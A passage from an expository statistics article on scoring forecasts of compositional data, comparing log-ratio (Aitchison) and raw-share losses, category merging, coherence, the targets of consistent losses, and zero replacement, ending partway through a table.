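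In one design the factors act on the clr values, and in another they act on the shares directly. In the third, each state divides its revenue according to its leaning towards each source and the source's price. Doubling a source's price multiplies the source's weight by about 0.66. The table gives the average error against the true composition without the policy, with share errors in percentage points.

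| How the shares arise | Common shock | Aitchison error, log-ratio method | Aitchison error, raw-share method | Share error, log-ratio method (points) | Share error, raw-share method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors act on clr values | No | 0.162 | 0.169 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| Factors act on clr values | Yes | 0.159 | 0.170 | 3.01 | 3.19 |
| Factors act on shares | No | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
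| Factors act on shares | Yes | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Spending rule | No | 0.151 | 0.155 | 2.86 | 2.92 |
| Spending rule | Yes | 0.153 | 0.159 | 2.86 | 2.98 |

The log-ratio method does better by 2% to 6% where ratios drive the data, and the raw-share method does better by 6% to 12% where additive factors do. Boussim gives no standard errors for these averages, so the smallest gaps could be noise. The two error measures rank the methods the same way in all six settings, so here the way the shares arise matters more than the choice of measure.

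Boussim puts most weight on the spending rule because it wasn't written to suit either method, but it isn't neutral. Like the multinomial-choice rule, it divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, so the logarithm of the ratio between two sources is a sum of leanings, price effects and noise. Boussim acknowledges that the formula naturally gives meaning to log-ratios, and doesn't claim that the log-ratio method is always better.

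In the New York school-funding case, each method fits the years before the cut better by its own measure. The typical Aitchison error is 0.051 for the log-ratio method and 0.074 for the raw-share method, while the typical share errors are 0.99 and 0.84 points respectively. The log-ratio method spreads its weight over fourteen states, with the most (27%) on Virginia, while the raw-share method puts 54% on Ohio.

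The p-values of 0.040 and 0.140 come from repeating the analysis as if each of the 50 states in turn had made New York's cut, then ranking the states by how much the gap grew afterwards. New York ranks second with log-ratios and seventh with raw shares. When Boussim multiplied all the states' shares by common factors, in eight different ways, the log-ratio p-value stayed at 0.040 while the raw-share p-value ranged from 0.14 to 0.22.

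The case doesn't show which conclusion is right, because nobody knows what New York's funding would have been without the cut, and a smaller p-value isn't evidence of a better method. The application to forecasting is also indirect, because an evaluator already has the outcome and only needs to score the forecast, with no donors to weight. The choice-rule argument still applies, but the simulations don't show which loss better identifies a good forecaster.

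### Merging categories can remove the difference

Suppose the electricity statistics reported wind and solar as one category. The outcome would be (50, 30, 20)%, A would be (46, 32, 22)% and B would be (54, 28, 18)%. A is 10% too high on the merged part and B is 10% too low. The distance falls from 0.61 to 0.135 for A and from 0.15 to 0.136 for B.

| Categories | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, nuclear, wind, solar | 0.615 | 0.147 |
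| Gas, nuclear and wind together, solar | 0.590 | 0.116 |
| Gas, nuclear, wind and solar together | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| Gas, everything else together | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Gas, nuclear, wind, solar in two equal halves | 0.773 | 0.149 |

The total absolute error is 8 points for both forecasts in every row. It could fall if a merger combined an overestimate with an underestimate, but none of these mergers does.

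Merging parts never increases the Aitchison distance. The merged part's ratio of forecast to outcome is a weighted average of its parts' ratios, so its log error lies between theirs. Replacing two numbers with one that lies between them can't raise the sum of squared deviations. But merging can lower one forecaster's distance far more than another's. A loses nearly all of its distance when solar is merged with wind, because doubling a 2% share makes only a small error in a 20% share.

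The last row shows the opposite effect. Suppose half of the solar power comes from rooftops and half from solar farms, and A overstates both by a factor of two. Listing them separately adds no information about A's accuracy, yet A's distance rises from 0.615 to 0.773. Greenacre and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which dividing one part into ten equal parts multiplies its contribution to the variance by ten. They argue that splitting or merging parts that always move in proportion should make no difference, and that weighting the parts would achieve this.

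One textbook by supporters of log-ratios dismisses merging categories as incompatible with its techniques. Greenacre and colleagues reply that it is unscientific to forbid something researchers do all the time because of a mathematical argument alone. Biochemists, for example, routinely add up all the saturated fatty acids, and Aitchison himself defined merged parts in his early work. The objection is even harder to sustain for forecasts, because published categories are often merged already, such as an energy agency's "other renewables" or the "others" row in an opinion poll.

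No list of parts is neutral. Someone planning backup for variable generation may need only the combined share of wind and solar, and for that user A and B are equally good. A supplier of solar equipment needs the solar share on its own. The person running the comparison should choose the categories to suit the user's needs before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise they can choose categories that make either forecast win, because B wins easily with four parts, the two are practically level if wind and solar are merged, and A wins if solar is left out.

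### The dispute over coherence

Much of the case for log-ratios rests on a principle that Aitchison called subcompositional coherence. If one scientist has a full composition and another has only some of its parts, they should reach the same conclusions about relations among the parts they both have.

Greenacre and colleagues use a soil survey of Northern Ireland, which covers 52 chemical elements in 6,799 samples, to illustrate the problem the Aitchison distance is meant to solve. Across the full composition, the shares of lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of 0.479. A geochemist who studies only the nine rare earth elements, and rescales their shares to sum to one, finds a correlation of −0.344 between the same two elements. The ratio of lanthanum to yttrium in each sample is the same whether or not the shares are rescaled, so an analysis of ratios avoids the contradiction.

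Scealy and Welsh (2014), in *Colours and cocktails*, argued that log-ratio methods don't satisfy coherence and that their supporters apply it selectively. Tsagris and colleagues, who summarise the argument, give the example of analyses designed to resist outliers, since an outlier may be hidden in the full composition but visible in some of its parts. According to their summary, Scealy and Welsh also objected that Aitchison's supporters derived the principles from the features of log-ratio methods, then used the principles to justify those methods as the only valid ones.

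The electricity mix shows a practical limit of coherence. The clr value of gas is 1.19 with all four sources and 0.51 without solar, although the ratios of gas to nuclear and wind are the same. Two evaluators can therefore use the Aitchison distance correctly and disagree, because forecast B ranks first on all four shares and forecast A ranks first on gas, nuclear and wind alone.

The evaluators' disagreement arguably doesn't violate coherence, because Aitchison's principle covers only relations within the common parts. Both evaluators agree that A put the ratio of gas to nuclear at 1.44 when it was 1.67, and they would agree on any other ratio that doesn't involve solar. They disagree about the overall ranking because only one of them counts the error involving solar. This is a fair defence, but it means that coherence doesn't prevent the ranking from depending on the list of parts.

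The charge of circular reasoning is harder to answer. Coenders and colleagues consider alternatives such as power transformations, which raise shares to a power and can therefore handle zeros. They set these aside for conflicting with the basic principles of compositional analysis and the associated geometry, but that is no reason for someone who doubts the principles. The popularity of log-ratios isn't a reason to prefer them either. *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis* observes that other methods have made little impact because researchers came to identify compositional analysis with log-ratios.

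Greenacre and colleagues keep log-ratios as a reference but say that a method needs to be only approximately coherent. To test this, they drew random subsets of 4 to 44 of the 52 elements and compared the distances between elements in each subset with those in the full composition. They used the chi-square distance, which isn't based on logarithms. The median agreement was very close to 1, where 1 is perfect, though some of the small subsets did worse. For the nine rare earths, the agreement was 0.972, rising to 0.998 when they first took square roots of the shares.

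The evidence is good for soil chemistry, but it gives little support for using the distance to judge a forecast of four fuels' shares. Greenacre and colleagues say that incoherence matters less as the number of parts grows, and most forecasts of shares have few parts. Their test measured the distances between elements across thousands of samples, not whether two forecasts of one outcome still rank the same way when a part is removed.

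Aitchison lists a long series of letters in the journal *Mathematical Geology* between 1988 and 2002, some of them about the distance itself. In 2000 he and three colleagues published "Logratio analysis and compositional distance". Rehder and Zier (2001) commented on it in *Letter to the Editor*, and Aitchison's group responded with *Reply to letter to the editor by S. Rehder and U. Zier*. Aitchison joked that the critics suffered from "transformation resistance syndrome" and judged that log-ratio methods had withstood their attacks.

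Aitchison was less dogmatic about the geometry than some of his followers. In a 2008 address quoted by Greenacre and colleagues, he warned against the "pure-mathematical trap" of believing that every problem with compositions must depend on it. He was criticising the insistence on isometric log-ratios, but the warning applies equally to choosing a loss for its elegant properties without considering the consequences of the errors.

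Firth and Sammut prefer to analyse shares without taking logarithms, because the underlying amounts add up physically. The time someone spends on two activities is the sum of the times spent on each, and terawatt-hours from two power stations add in the same way. For such quantities they consider it natural, even essential, to model arithmetic averages on the original scale.

Firth and Sammut also treat errors as relative. In their model, each measured amount is the object's expected total multiplied by the true share and by a random factor that averages 1, so a part twice as large has errors twice as large. If the random factors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, the model is the same as one of Aitchison's. But Firth and Sammut take the logarithm of the expected share, while the log-ratio approach takes the expectation of the logarithm.

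An example from Aitchison's 1986 book, on how the shares of sand, silt and clay in an Arctic lake bed vary with depth, shows the difference. Firth and Sammut fitted both models to the same samples. The log-ratio curve is pulled towards samples in which one of the three shares is close to zero, because a small change in a tiny share changes its logarithm a lot.

Firth and Sammut accept that their method violates Aitchison's principle of coherence and call this "no bad thing". Observed shares contain errors from sampling, rounding and measurement. They argue that any requirement for the ratio between two parts to be unaffected by the others applies to the model of the true shares, and that there is no reason to impose it on imperfect data. Forecast evaluators face the same issue whenever the outcome is an estimate. The Australian unemployment share of 6.366%, for example, came from a survey,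 and a different sample would have given a slightly different outcome.

Firth and Sammut's other complaint applies even when the outcome is known exactly. Log-ratio methods in effect target the geometric mean of the possible shares, but Firth and Sammut want the arithmetic mean for amounts that add up.

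## Which single forecast the distance rewards

Firth and Sammut's complaint about geometric means matters to anyone who issues a point forecast. An uncertain forecaster must pick one composition to represent a range of possible outcomes, and the loss determines which one scores best on average. Under the squared Aitchison distance, it is the centre, which is the geometric mean of each part across the possible outcomes, rescaled so that the parts add up to 1. Under squared errors in percentage points, it is the expected shares, the ordinary average of the possible outcomes. The two nearly coincide when the forecaster is fairly sure of every share, but they can be far apart for a small, uncertain part.

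### Each loss has a target

Suppose a forecaster thinks solar's share next year will be either 1% or 4%, with equal probability. If the penalty is the squared error in percentage points, the best forecast is 2.5%, with an expected penalty of 2.25, compared with 2.5 for a forecast of 2%. If the penalty is the squared error in the natural logarithm of the share, the best forecast given the same beliefs is 2%, with an expected penalty of 0.48, compared with 0.53 for a forecast of 2.5%.

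Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, builds a general theory on this observation. A loss L is consistent for a summary of the forecaster's beliefs, such as the mean, if issuing that summary gives the lowest expected loss, whatever the beliefs are:

E[L(t, Y)] ≤ E[L(x, Y)] for every possible forecast x

Here t is the summary that the loss targets, Y is the uncertain outcome, and E is the average over the forecaster's beliefs. The loss is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

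A forecaster who knows the process that generates the data can still score worse than one who doesn't, if the forecast doesn't suit the loss. Gneiting showed this by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and comparing three forecasters. The statistician knows the process and always issues the true mean, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and an absolute percentage error about 18 times smaller. The optimist does best when the error is divided by the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who knows the process and issues the best forecast for each loss, matches the statistician on squared error and beats everyone on the other three losses,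 for which the mean is not the best forecast.

### Why the squared distance has the centre as its target

Write clr(Y) for the clr values of the uncertain outcome and m for their average over the forecaster's beliefs. The entries of m add up to zero, so they are the clr values of some composition. Exponentiating and closing them gives that composition:

share of part i in the centre = exp(E[ln Yᵢ]) / (exp(E[ln Y₁]) + … + exp(E[ln Y_D]))

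The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean, so this is the centre, c. For any forecast f, the error in clr values splits into two pieces:

clr(f) − clr(Y) = [clr(f) − m] + [m − clr(Y)]

Squaring this and adding over the parts gives the square of each piece plus twice their product. The first piece is fixed once the forecast is made, and the second averages zero over the beliefs, because m is the average of clr(Y). The product therefore averages zero too, leaving

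E[d(f, Y)²] = E[d(c, Y)²] + d(f, c)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the possible outcomes around their centre, which Mateu-Figueras, Pawlowsky-Glahn and Egozcue (2008) call the metric variance in *The normal distribution in some constrained sample spaces*. The forecast does not affect it. The second term is the squared Aitchison distance from the forecast to the centre, which is zero only if the forecast is the centre. The squared Aitchison distance is therefore strictly consistent for the centre, provided the spread is finite. This condition excludes beliefs that give positive probability to any share being zero.

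This is one case of a general rule given in *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021). If a loss is consistent for the mean, applying it to transformed outcomes makes it consistent for the mean of the transformed outcomes. Here the loss is squared error and the transformation is the clr.

The same gap between the two summaries occurs in data that can only be positive. Mateu-Figueras and colleagues recount that Francis Galton proposed the geometric mean for such data in 1879 because their errors are often relative. If the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², its geometric mean is exp(μ) and its ordinary mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is larger, and the gap grows as the logarithm becomes more uncertain. In a composition, a part with a very uncertain logarithm therefore has a smaller share in the centre than in the expected shares, and closure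 adds the difference to the other parts.

### An example with Dirichlet beliefs

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard probability distribution for compositions, with one positive parameter per part. Dividing each parameter by their total gives the expected shares, and a larger total means that the outcome is likely to be closer to them. For example, parameters of (4.5, 4.5, 1) add up to 10, so the expected shares are (45, 45, 10)%. A forecaster with this distribution is quite unsure, as the standard deviation is 15 percentage points for each large part and 9 for the small one. The small part has a 61% chance of ending up below its expected share of 10%.

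Finding the centre requires the average logarithm of each share. Katz (2025), in *Centered-Innovation MA for Bayesian Dirichlet ARMA*, gives the formula:

E[ln Yᵢ] = ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(α₀)

where αᵢ is the part's parameter, α₀ is the total and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The proof uses the fact that a probability density always integrates to 1. Changing a parameter can't alter that, so the derivative of the log density with respect to αᵢ must average zero. The derivative is ψ(α₀) − ψ(αᵢ) + ln yᵢ, and setting its average to zero gives the formula.

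The digamma function satisfies ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, so adding 1/0.5, 1/1.5, 1/2.5 and 1/3.5 to ψ(0.5) = −1.9635 gives ψ(4.5) = 1.3889. The other values are ψ(1) = −0.5772 and ψ(10) = 2.2518.

| | Large parts (each) | Small part |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 4.5 | 1 |
| Average logarithm of the share | −0.8629 | −2.8290 |
| Geometric mean of the share | 42.19% | 5.91% |
| Centre, after closure | 46.7% | 6.5% |
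| Expected share | 45% | 10% |

The three geometric means add up to 90.3%, so closure raises them all by the same factor. In the resulting centre, the small part's share is about a third below its expected share.

The unavoidable spread has a formula too. According to *Attractor-Based Coevolving Dot Product Random Graph Model* (2025), the variance of ln Yᵢ is ψ′(αᵢ) − ψ′(α₀), where ψ′ is the trigamma function, the derivative of the digamma function, and the covariance between any two of the logarithms is −ψ′(α₀). The term in α₀ is common to all the logarithms, so centring removes it:

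E[d(c, Y)²] = ((D − 1)/D) × [ψ′(α₁) + … + ψ′(α_D)]

The values are ψ′(4.5) = 0.2487 and ψ′(1) = 1.6449, so the spread is 2/3 × (0.2487 + 0.2487 + 1.6449) = 1.43. The small part accounts for 77% of the sum.

Each large part is 4.5 times the small one in the expected shares and 7.14 times in the centre. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 0.462, so by the rule for a single wrong part, the squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.462² × 2/3 = 0.14. A forecaster who issues the expected shares therefore has an expected squared distance of 1.57, which is 10% more than that of a forecaster who issues the centre.

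| Forecast | Expected squared Aitchison distance | Expected sum of squared errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shares (45, 45, 10)% | 1.571 | 532 |
| Centre (46.7, 46.7, 6.5)% | 1.428 | 550 |

Each forecast scores best under the loss that has it as a target, and the penalty for issuing the wrong one can be large enough to reverse a ranking. For example, a rival might issue the centre with one part 50% too large relative to the other two. That forecast's squared Aitchison distance from the centre is 0.11, so under this distance the rival beats, on average, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports the expected shares. Some published comparisons run this risk because they score expected shares with the Aitchison distance.

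How much it matters depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. Katz derives an approximation for the gap between the two summaries, measured in the log-ratio of parts i and j:

gap ≈ (1/(2α₀)) × (1/μᵢ − 1/μⱼ)

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the expected shares. The gap grows as the smaller share shrinks, and it shrinks as the total of the parameters grows. Scaling up the parameters in the example leaves the expected shares at (45, 45, 10)% and makes the forecaster more certain.

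| Total of the parameters | Centre (%) | Unavoidable spread | Extra from issuing expected shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (46.7, 46.7, 6.5) | 1.428 | 0.142 (10%) |
| 40 | (45.4, 45.4, 9.1) | 0.265 | 0.007 (2.6%) |
| 100 | (45.2, 45.2, 9.6) | 0.100 | 0.001 (1.0%) |

With a total of 100, the small part's standard deviation is about 3 points, and choosing the wrong summary hardly affects the score. Forecasts are often this precise for the next month but usually not for several years ahead.

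In R, `a <- c(4.5, 4.5, 1); g <- exp(digamma(a)); g/sum(g)` returns the centre, and `(1 - 1/length(a)) * sum(trigamma(a))` returns the spread. Many forecasting models produce simulated outcomes instead of a formula. If these are in a table `Y` with one composition per row, `g <- exp(colMeans(log(Y))); g/sum(g)` gives the centre and `colMeans(Y)` gives the expected shares.

### Averaging distances without squaring them

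Averaging Aitchison distances without squaring them changes which forecast has the lowest expected score. Gneiting notes that the forecast that minimises an expected squared distance is conventionally called a Fréchet mean, and the one that minimises an expected distance a Fréchet median. For the Aitchison distance, the Fréchet mean is the centre, and the Fréchet median is the spatial median of the clr values, converted back to shares.

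*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) identifies the spatial median as the point from which arrows of length 1, drawn towards each possible outcome, average to zero. Because the arrows are equally long, a distant outcome has no more influence than a nearby one, which makes the spatial median resistant to outliers. For the mean, the arrows extend all the way to the outcomes, so distant outcomes have more influence.

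An example with two possible outcomes shows the difference. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to the electricity mix (50, 30, 18, 2)% and a 40% chance to (46, 32, 18, 4)%, which was forecast A. The Aitchison distance between the two mixes is 0.615.

| Forecast | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier mix, (50, 30, 18, 2)% | 0.246 | 0.151 |
| The centre, (48.5, 30.9, 18.0, 2.6)% | 0.295 | 0.091 |

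If the evaluator averages the distances, the best forecast is the likelier mix itself, whatever the other mix is. This is true whenever there are two possible outcomes with unequal probabilities. Moving the forecast away from the likelier mix brings it closer to the other by at most the same distance, so the move raises the average distance. If the evaluator averages the squared distances, the best forecast is the centre, which in clr values lies 40% of the way from the likelier mix to the other.

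The spatial median equals the centre if the clr values of the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically around the centre, as they are when the log-ratios are normally distributed. In the Dirichlet example they aren't symmetric, because the small part has a long tail of tiny values. That tail lowers the small part's share more in the centre than in the spatial median, so the spatial median gives the small part a little more than 6.5%.

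Taking the square root of the average squared distance doesn't change how forecasters rank, because a larger average always has a larger root. If the root is taken of each squared distance before averaging, the score rewards a different forecast.

*Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* describes one compromise between the two, a robust alternative to the centre that limits the influence of any single outcome. This estimator comes from another loss, so an evaluator who prefers it has to score forecasts with that loss.

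### Quantities need expected shares, ratios need the centre

A planner who multiplies the forecast shares by a total to get quantities needs the expected shares. In the Dirichlet example, suppose the total is 100 terawatt-hours every year. The small part will average 10 terawatt-hours a year, but multiplying the total by the centre gives 6.5, so over ten years the forecast will be about 35 terawatt-hours too low. The expected shares give the right average for every part and for any sum of parts, such as wind and solar together.

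Multiplying the expected share by the expected total gives the exact expected quantity only if the total is known or unrelated to the shares. If solar's share tends to be high in years when demand is low, the product overstates expected solar output. The planner should then ask for forecasts of the quantities themselves.

The centre suits a user who cares about ratios. Its ratio between any two parts is the geometric mean of the possible ratios, so a doubling and an equally likely halving cancel out. In the Dirichlet example, the centre's ratio of a large part to the small one is 7.1, while the arithmetic mean of that ratio is infinite because the small part can come arbitrarily close to zero. For shares that follow the multinomial-choice rule, the clr values of the centre are the expected attractiveness of each option relative to the average option, so the centre is the natural forecast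 for someone who wants to know how appealing each party or brand will be.

The ordinary average and the centre also react differently when the list of parts changes. Allard and Marchant (2015), in *Means and covariance functions for geostatistical compositional data*, give the example of the compositions (60, 30, 10)% and (30, 30, 40)%. The ordinary average is (45, 30, 25)%, but the centre is (45.9, 32.5, 21.6)%, so the second part has a larger share in the centre than the 30% it has in both compositions.

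Merging the first and third parts turns both compositions into (70, 30)%, so the second part of the centre falls back to 30%. Its expected share is 30% with or without the merger. Leaving a part out can change the ratios between the remaining expected shares, but not those in the centre. Without the third part, the two compositions become (66.7, 33.3)% and (50, 50)%, which average (58.3, 41.7)%, whereas rescaling the first two of the original expected shares to sum to 100% gives (60, 40)%. The centre is (58.6, 41.4)% whether the third part is dropped before or after calculating it.

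Allard and Marchant prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They require that the average of identical compositions be that same composition, that a part's average depend only on that part's own values, and that small changes in the data change the average only slightly. With three or more parts, only weighted arithmetic averages with the same weights for every part meet all three conditions. The second condition gives each part its own averaging rule, and these rules must be linear for the results to always add up to 1. They have mining and soil remediation in mind, where engineers need the total amount of a material in a given volume. They call it an open question whether their condition on parts is a better starting point than Aitchison's principle of coherence.

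### Whether the centre is typical

Aitchison had another argument for the centre. In a 1989 passage that Allard and Marchant quote, he called the arithmetic mean "clearly useless as a measure of location" because it can fall outside the cloud of data. If compositions lie along a curve, their arithmetic mean lies inside the bend, where there may be no data. He thought the geometric mean worked equally well for curved and straighter clouds.

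Two critics disagreed. R. F. Shurtz pointed out in 2000 that the geometric mean can also fall outside the data, and W. E. Sharp found many such cases in 2006 among samples of a rock called hongite. In Sharp's most striking case, an artificial data set, one part has the same share in every sample. The arithmetic mean keeps that share, but the geometric mean doesn't. The same thing happens to the 30% share in Allard and Marchant's example.

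Sharp proposed a third summary, the graph median. The method links all the samples in a network with the shortest possible total length, where the length of a link is the share of the whole that would have to move between parts to turn one sample into the other. It then repeatedly removes the outermost links until one sample or a pair remains. The median is that sample or the midpoint of the pair, so it is always close to the data. But Allard and Marchant object that it is complicated to compute, has no simple relation to a total quantity, and can jump when the data change slightly.

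The dispute is about describing data and settles little about forecasts. Which mean lies within the data depends on the data's shape, and neither side's examples show that one mean is always typical. A planner who needs the average quantity of solar power is right to use the expected shares, even if no single year resembles them.

### Losses that share a target

In *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, Navas (2026) explains that different summaries arise from different definitions of a straight line between two compositions. If the line changes each share at a constant rate, the summary is the arithmetic mean. If it changes each ratio by a constant factor per step, the summary is the centre. A third definition takes the square roots of the shares, which places every composition on a sphere, and follows the shortest path along the surface. Its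 summary is the Fréchet mean for the distance measured along that surface. In each case, the summary is the composition at which the starting velocities of the straight lines to the possible outcomes average to zero. Navas concludes that the choice of geometry depends on the problem and that there is no preferred way to make it from the data.

Losses that look alike can have different targets. The squared Hellinger distance adds up squared differences between the square roots of the shares. For the Dirichlet beliefs, its target is about (45.8, 45.8, 8.4)%, which gives the small part more than the centre does and less than the expected shares do.

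Fixing the target doesn't always fix the loss. Navas shows that many losses are consistent for the centre. They include the squared distance between additive log-ratios, whichever part is the reference, and the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σᵢ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / yᵢ)

Averaging this over the beliefs replaces ln yᵢ with E[ln Yᵢ], and the result is smallest when the forecast shares are proportional to exp(E[ln Yᵢ]), which is the centre again. (Swapping f and y gives the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its target is the expected shares.)

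These losses have the same best forecast but can rank other forecasts differently. In this example, the Dirichlet beliefs are the true probabilities, and forecasts P and Q both miss the centre. P doubles the small part relative to the others, giving (43.9, 43.9, 12.3)%. Q multiplies the first part by 1.9 relative to the others, giving (62.5, 32.9, 4.6)%.

| Forecast | Expected squared Aitchison distance | Expected reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence |
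|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.428 | 0.102 |
| P (small part doubled) | 1.749 | 0.124 |
| Q (large part × 1.9) | 1.703 | 0.152 |

Q scores better on the Aitchison distance because its one wrong ratio is slightly less wrong, and the distance doesn't weight parts by their size. P scores better on the divergence, which weights each part's log error by that part's forecast share. More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since both columns are long-run averages. The same problem arises among losses that all have the expected shares as their target, and Navas gives a numerical example of that too.

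The distance measured on the sphere is an exception. Navas proves that, with three or more parts and under some smoothness conditions, the square of this distance is essentially the only loss consistent for its target mean. So once an evaluator has chosen that target, every consistent loss ranks forecasters the same way. This advantage only matters to someone who wants a forecast of that mean.

Fissler and Ziegel (2018) point out in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* that strict consistency justifies comparing two forecasters only if one of them reports the true target. The squared Aitchison distance also ranks two wrong forecasts, because the extra loss is exactly the squared distance to the centre. The forecast nearer to the centre in Aitchison distance gets the lower loss, but an evaluator who measures nearness in percentage points may prefer the other one.

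Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reach the same conclusion about forecasts that are full probability distributions. Different scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the score has to suit how the forecast will be used.

### Announce the loss or the target first

Fissler and Ziegel recommend that if the user knows what forecast errors cost, the loss should be that cost. If the costs are unclear, the user should name the summary they want, and the evaluator should use a loss that is consistent for it. In both cases, they want the evaluator to choose the loss before looking at the data and tell the forecasters what it is. Choosing it beforehand prevents the evaluator from picking a loss that produces a preferred ranking.

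Asking for a "best forecast" of the electricity mix doesn't meet this standard. One forecaster may give the expected shares, another the centre and a third the most likely outcome, and the scores will then partly reflect how each one interpreted the request. Gneiting adds that a competition with several targets should let participants submit a different forecast for each. An evaluator who plans to report both squared errors in percentage points and squared Aitchison distances should therefore accept two compositions from each forecaster.

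Forecasters who supply a full probability distribution don't need to choose a single forecast, because the evaluator can compute whichever summary the loss requires. Gneiting shows that forecasters scored this way can't expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs.

If forecasters submit only a single composition, the evaluator has to tell them beforehand which one to submit. For the squared Aitchison distance, the evaluator should list the parts, ask for the closed geometric mean of the possible outcomes, and say that the score will be the average squared distance. Giving either the loss or the target is enough, because a forecaster can work out one from the other.

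## Zeros and very small shares

The squared Aitchison distance can't be calculated when a share is zero, because zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is zero replacement, which substitutes a small positive number for the zero, but the choice of number can change which forecaster gets the best score.

### What a single zero does

Suppose a country with the same four energy sources had a mix of (50, 32, 18, 0)% last year, with no solar power. For a forecast with 1% solar, the ratio of forecast to outcome is 1/0, so the log error for solar is infinite. The average log error is then infinite too, and subtracting it from solar's log error gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The R formula given earlier returns NaN ("not a number"), and the Excel formula returns an error.

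As solar's actual share shrinks towards zero while the forecast stays at 1%, the forecast becomes too large by a growing factor k, and the distance, roughly ln(k) × √(3/4), grows without limit. The same happens with every forecast that gave solar a positive share. In the limit, all these forecasts have the same infinite distance, whether they gave solar 0.01% or 40%.

A zero in a forecast affects only the score of the forecaster who issued it. An infinite penalty is defensible if the forecaster meant that solar power was impossible and the country then produced some, but it is harsh if a spreadsheet rounded 0.04% to 0.0%. Evaluators should therefore ask for unrounded shares.

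Leaving solar out of the calculation for that year would give a perfect score to a forecast of (35, 22.4, 12.6, 30)%, which has the other three sources in the right ratios but assigns 30% of the electricity to solar, which produced none. Skipping every undefined distance, as R does with `na.rm = TRUE`, favours forecasters who issue zeros, because the average then omits their worst dates.

### Where zeros come from

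A rounded zero stands for a positive share that was too small to report. If an energy agency publishes shares to one decimal place, 0.0% can mean anything below 0.05%.

Other zeros come from small samples. If 0.2% of voters support a party, a random poll of 1,000 people has a 13.5% chance of finding none of them. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* gives the example of a family that drinks occasionally but buys no alcohol during a short budget survey. The paper groups such cases with rounded zeros because the true share is positive in both.

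A structural zero, also called an essential zero, is a true absence rather than a small positive share recorded as zero. Porro, Rapallo and Sommariva (2025), in *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros*, give the example of spending on children's school services by families without children. Forecasting examples include solar power at night and a party that didn't stand in a region.

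The distinction matters because replacing a zero means estimating a hidden share, and a true absence has no hidden share. *Modelling structural zeros in compositional data via a zero-censored multivariate normal model* (2022) calls any replacement of such a zero "fundamentally inappropriate". Porro and colleagues also reject it, and describe the common practice of splitting the data into groups with the same pattern of zeros. An evaluator of hourly electricity forecasts can do this by scoring night and day hours separately and leaving solar out of the night scores. This works because everyone knows in advance when the sun will be down. But if a party withdraws from an election after the forecasts are in, leaving it out of the scores would excuse a forecaster who expected it to win 30%.

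The data don't always show why a share is zero. Song and Hong (2026), in *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries*, studied three-day diaries kept by 8,089 Korean adults, of whom 88.9% recorded no gaming. Of those who recorded none, 7.6% said in a survey that they had used online games in the past year. Their shares were zero because the diary was short, while other people with zeros never play.

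### Multiplicative replacement

Martín-Fernández, Barceló-Vidal and Pawlowsky-Glahn (2003), in *Dealing with Zeros and Missing Values in Compositional Data Sets*, proposed the standard method, called multiplicative replacement. With shares written as fractions of 1, it has three steps:

1. Choose a small positive value δᵢ for each part whose share is zero.
2. Put that value in place of the zero.
3. Multiply every other share by 1 minus the sum of the inserted values.

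In symbols, the new share is

yᵢ′ = δᵢ if yᵢ = 0

yᵢ′ = yᵢ × (1 − sum of the inserted values) if yᵢ > 0

With δ = 1%, the mix (50, 32, 18, 0)% becomes (49.5, 31.68, 17.82, 1)%. The ratios among gas, nuclear and wind stay the same because step 3 multiplies all three by 0.99. Adding one point to every share and rescaling would also remove the zero, but it would change the ratio of gas to wind from 2.78 to 2.68. When there are many zeros, the inserted values can add up to more than 1. Multiplicative replacement then fails because the remaining shares become negative.

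A common choice for rounded zeros is to replace them with 65% of the smallest share that would not round to zero. In a table rounded to one decimal place, that is 65% of 0.05%, or 0.0325%. For zeros in a sample, one can add a small number to every count before calculating the shares. In a poll of 1,000 people and four parties, adding ½ puts a party with no supporters at 0.05%, and adding 1 puts it at 0.10%. Both are standard choices, but for a forecast that is wrong only on that party, halving the replacement value changes the distance by about 0.60, the same distance as doubling one of four parts.

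Yamada and colleagues say there is no consensus on the best replacement value. They add 1 to each count in two of their datasets, but 10⁻¹⁰ to each share in a third, which has only proportions. Using 10⁻¹⁰ could let a single forecast dominate a comparison. If solar is set to that value in the outcome, a forecast of 1% solar with the other shares in the right ratio has a distance of 16, or 255 when squared. The squared distances of nearly 12,000 forecasts as good as forecast B would add up to the same total.

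### The replacement value can decide the winner

Forecasts C and D are both for a mix of 50% gas, 32% nuclear, 18% wind and 0% solar. C is (49.5, 31.68, 17.82, 1)%, which has the ratios among gas, nuclear and wind exactly right but puts 1% in solar. D is (59.5, 25, 15, 0.5)%, which overstates gas by 9.5 points, understates nuclear by 7 and wind by 3, and puts 0.5% in solar. The total absolute error is 2 points for C and 20 for D.

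| Value in place of the zero | Distance of C | Distance of D | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
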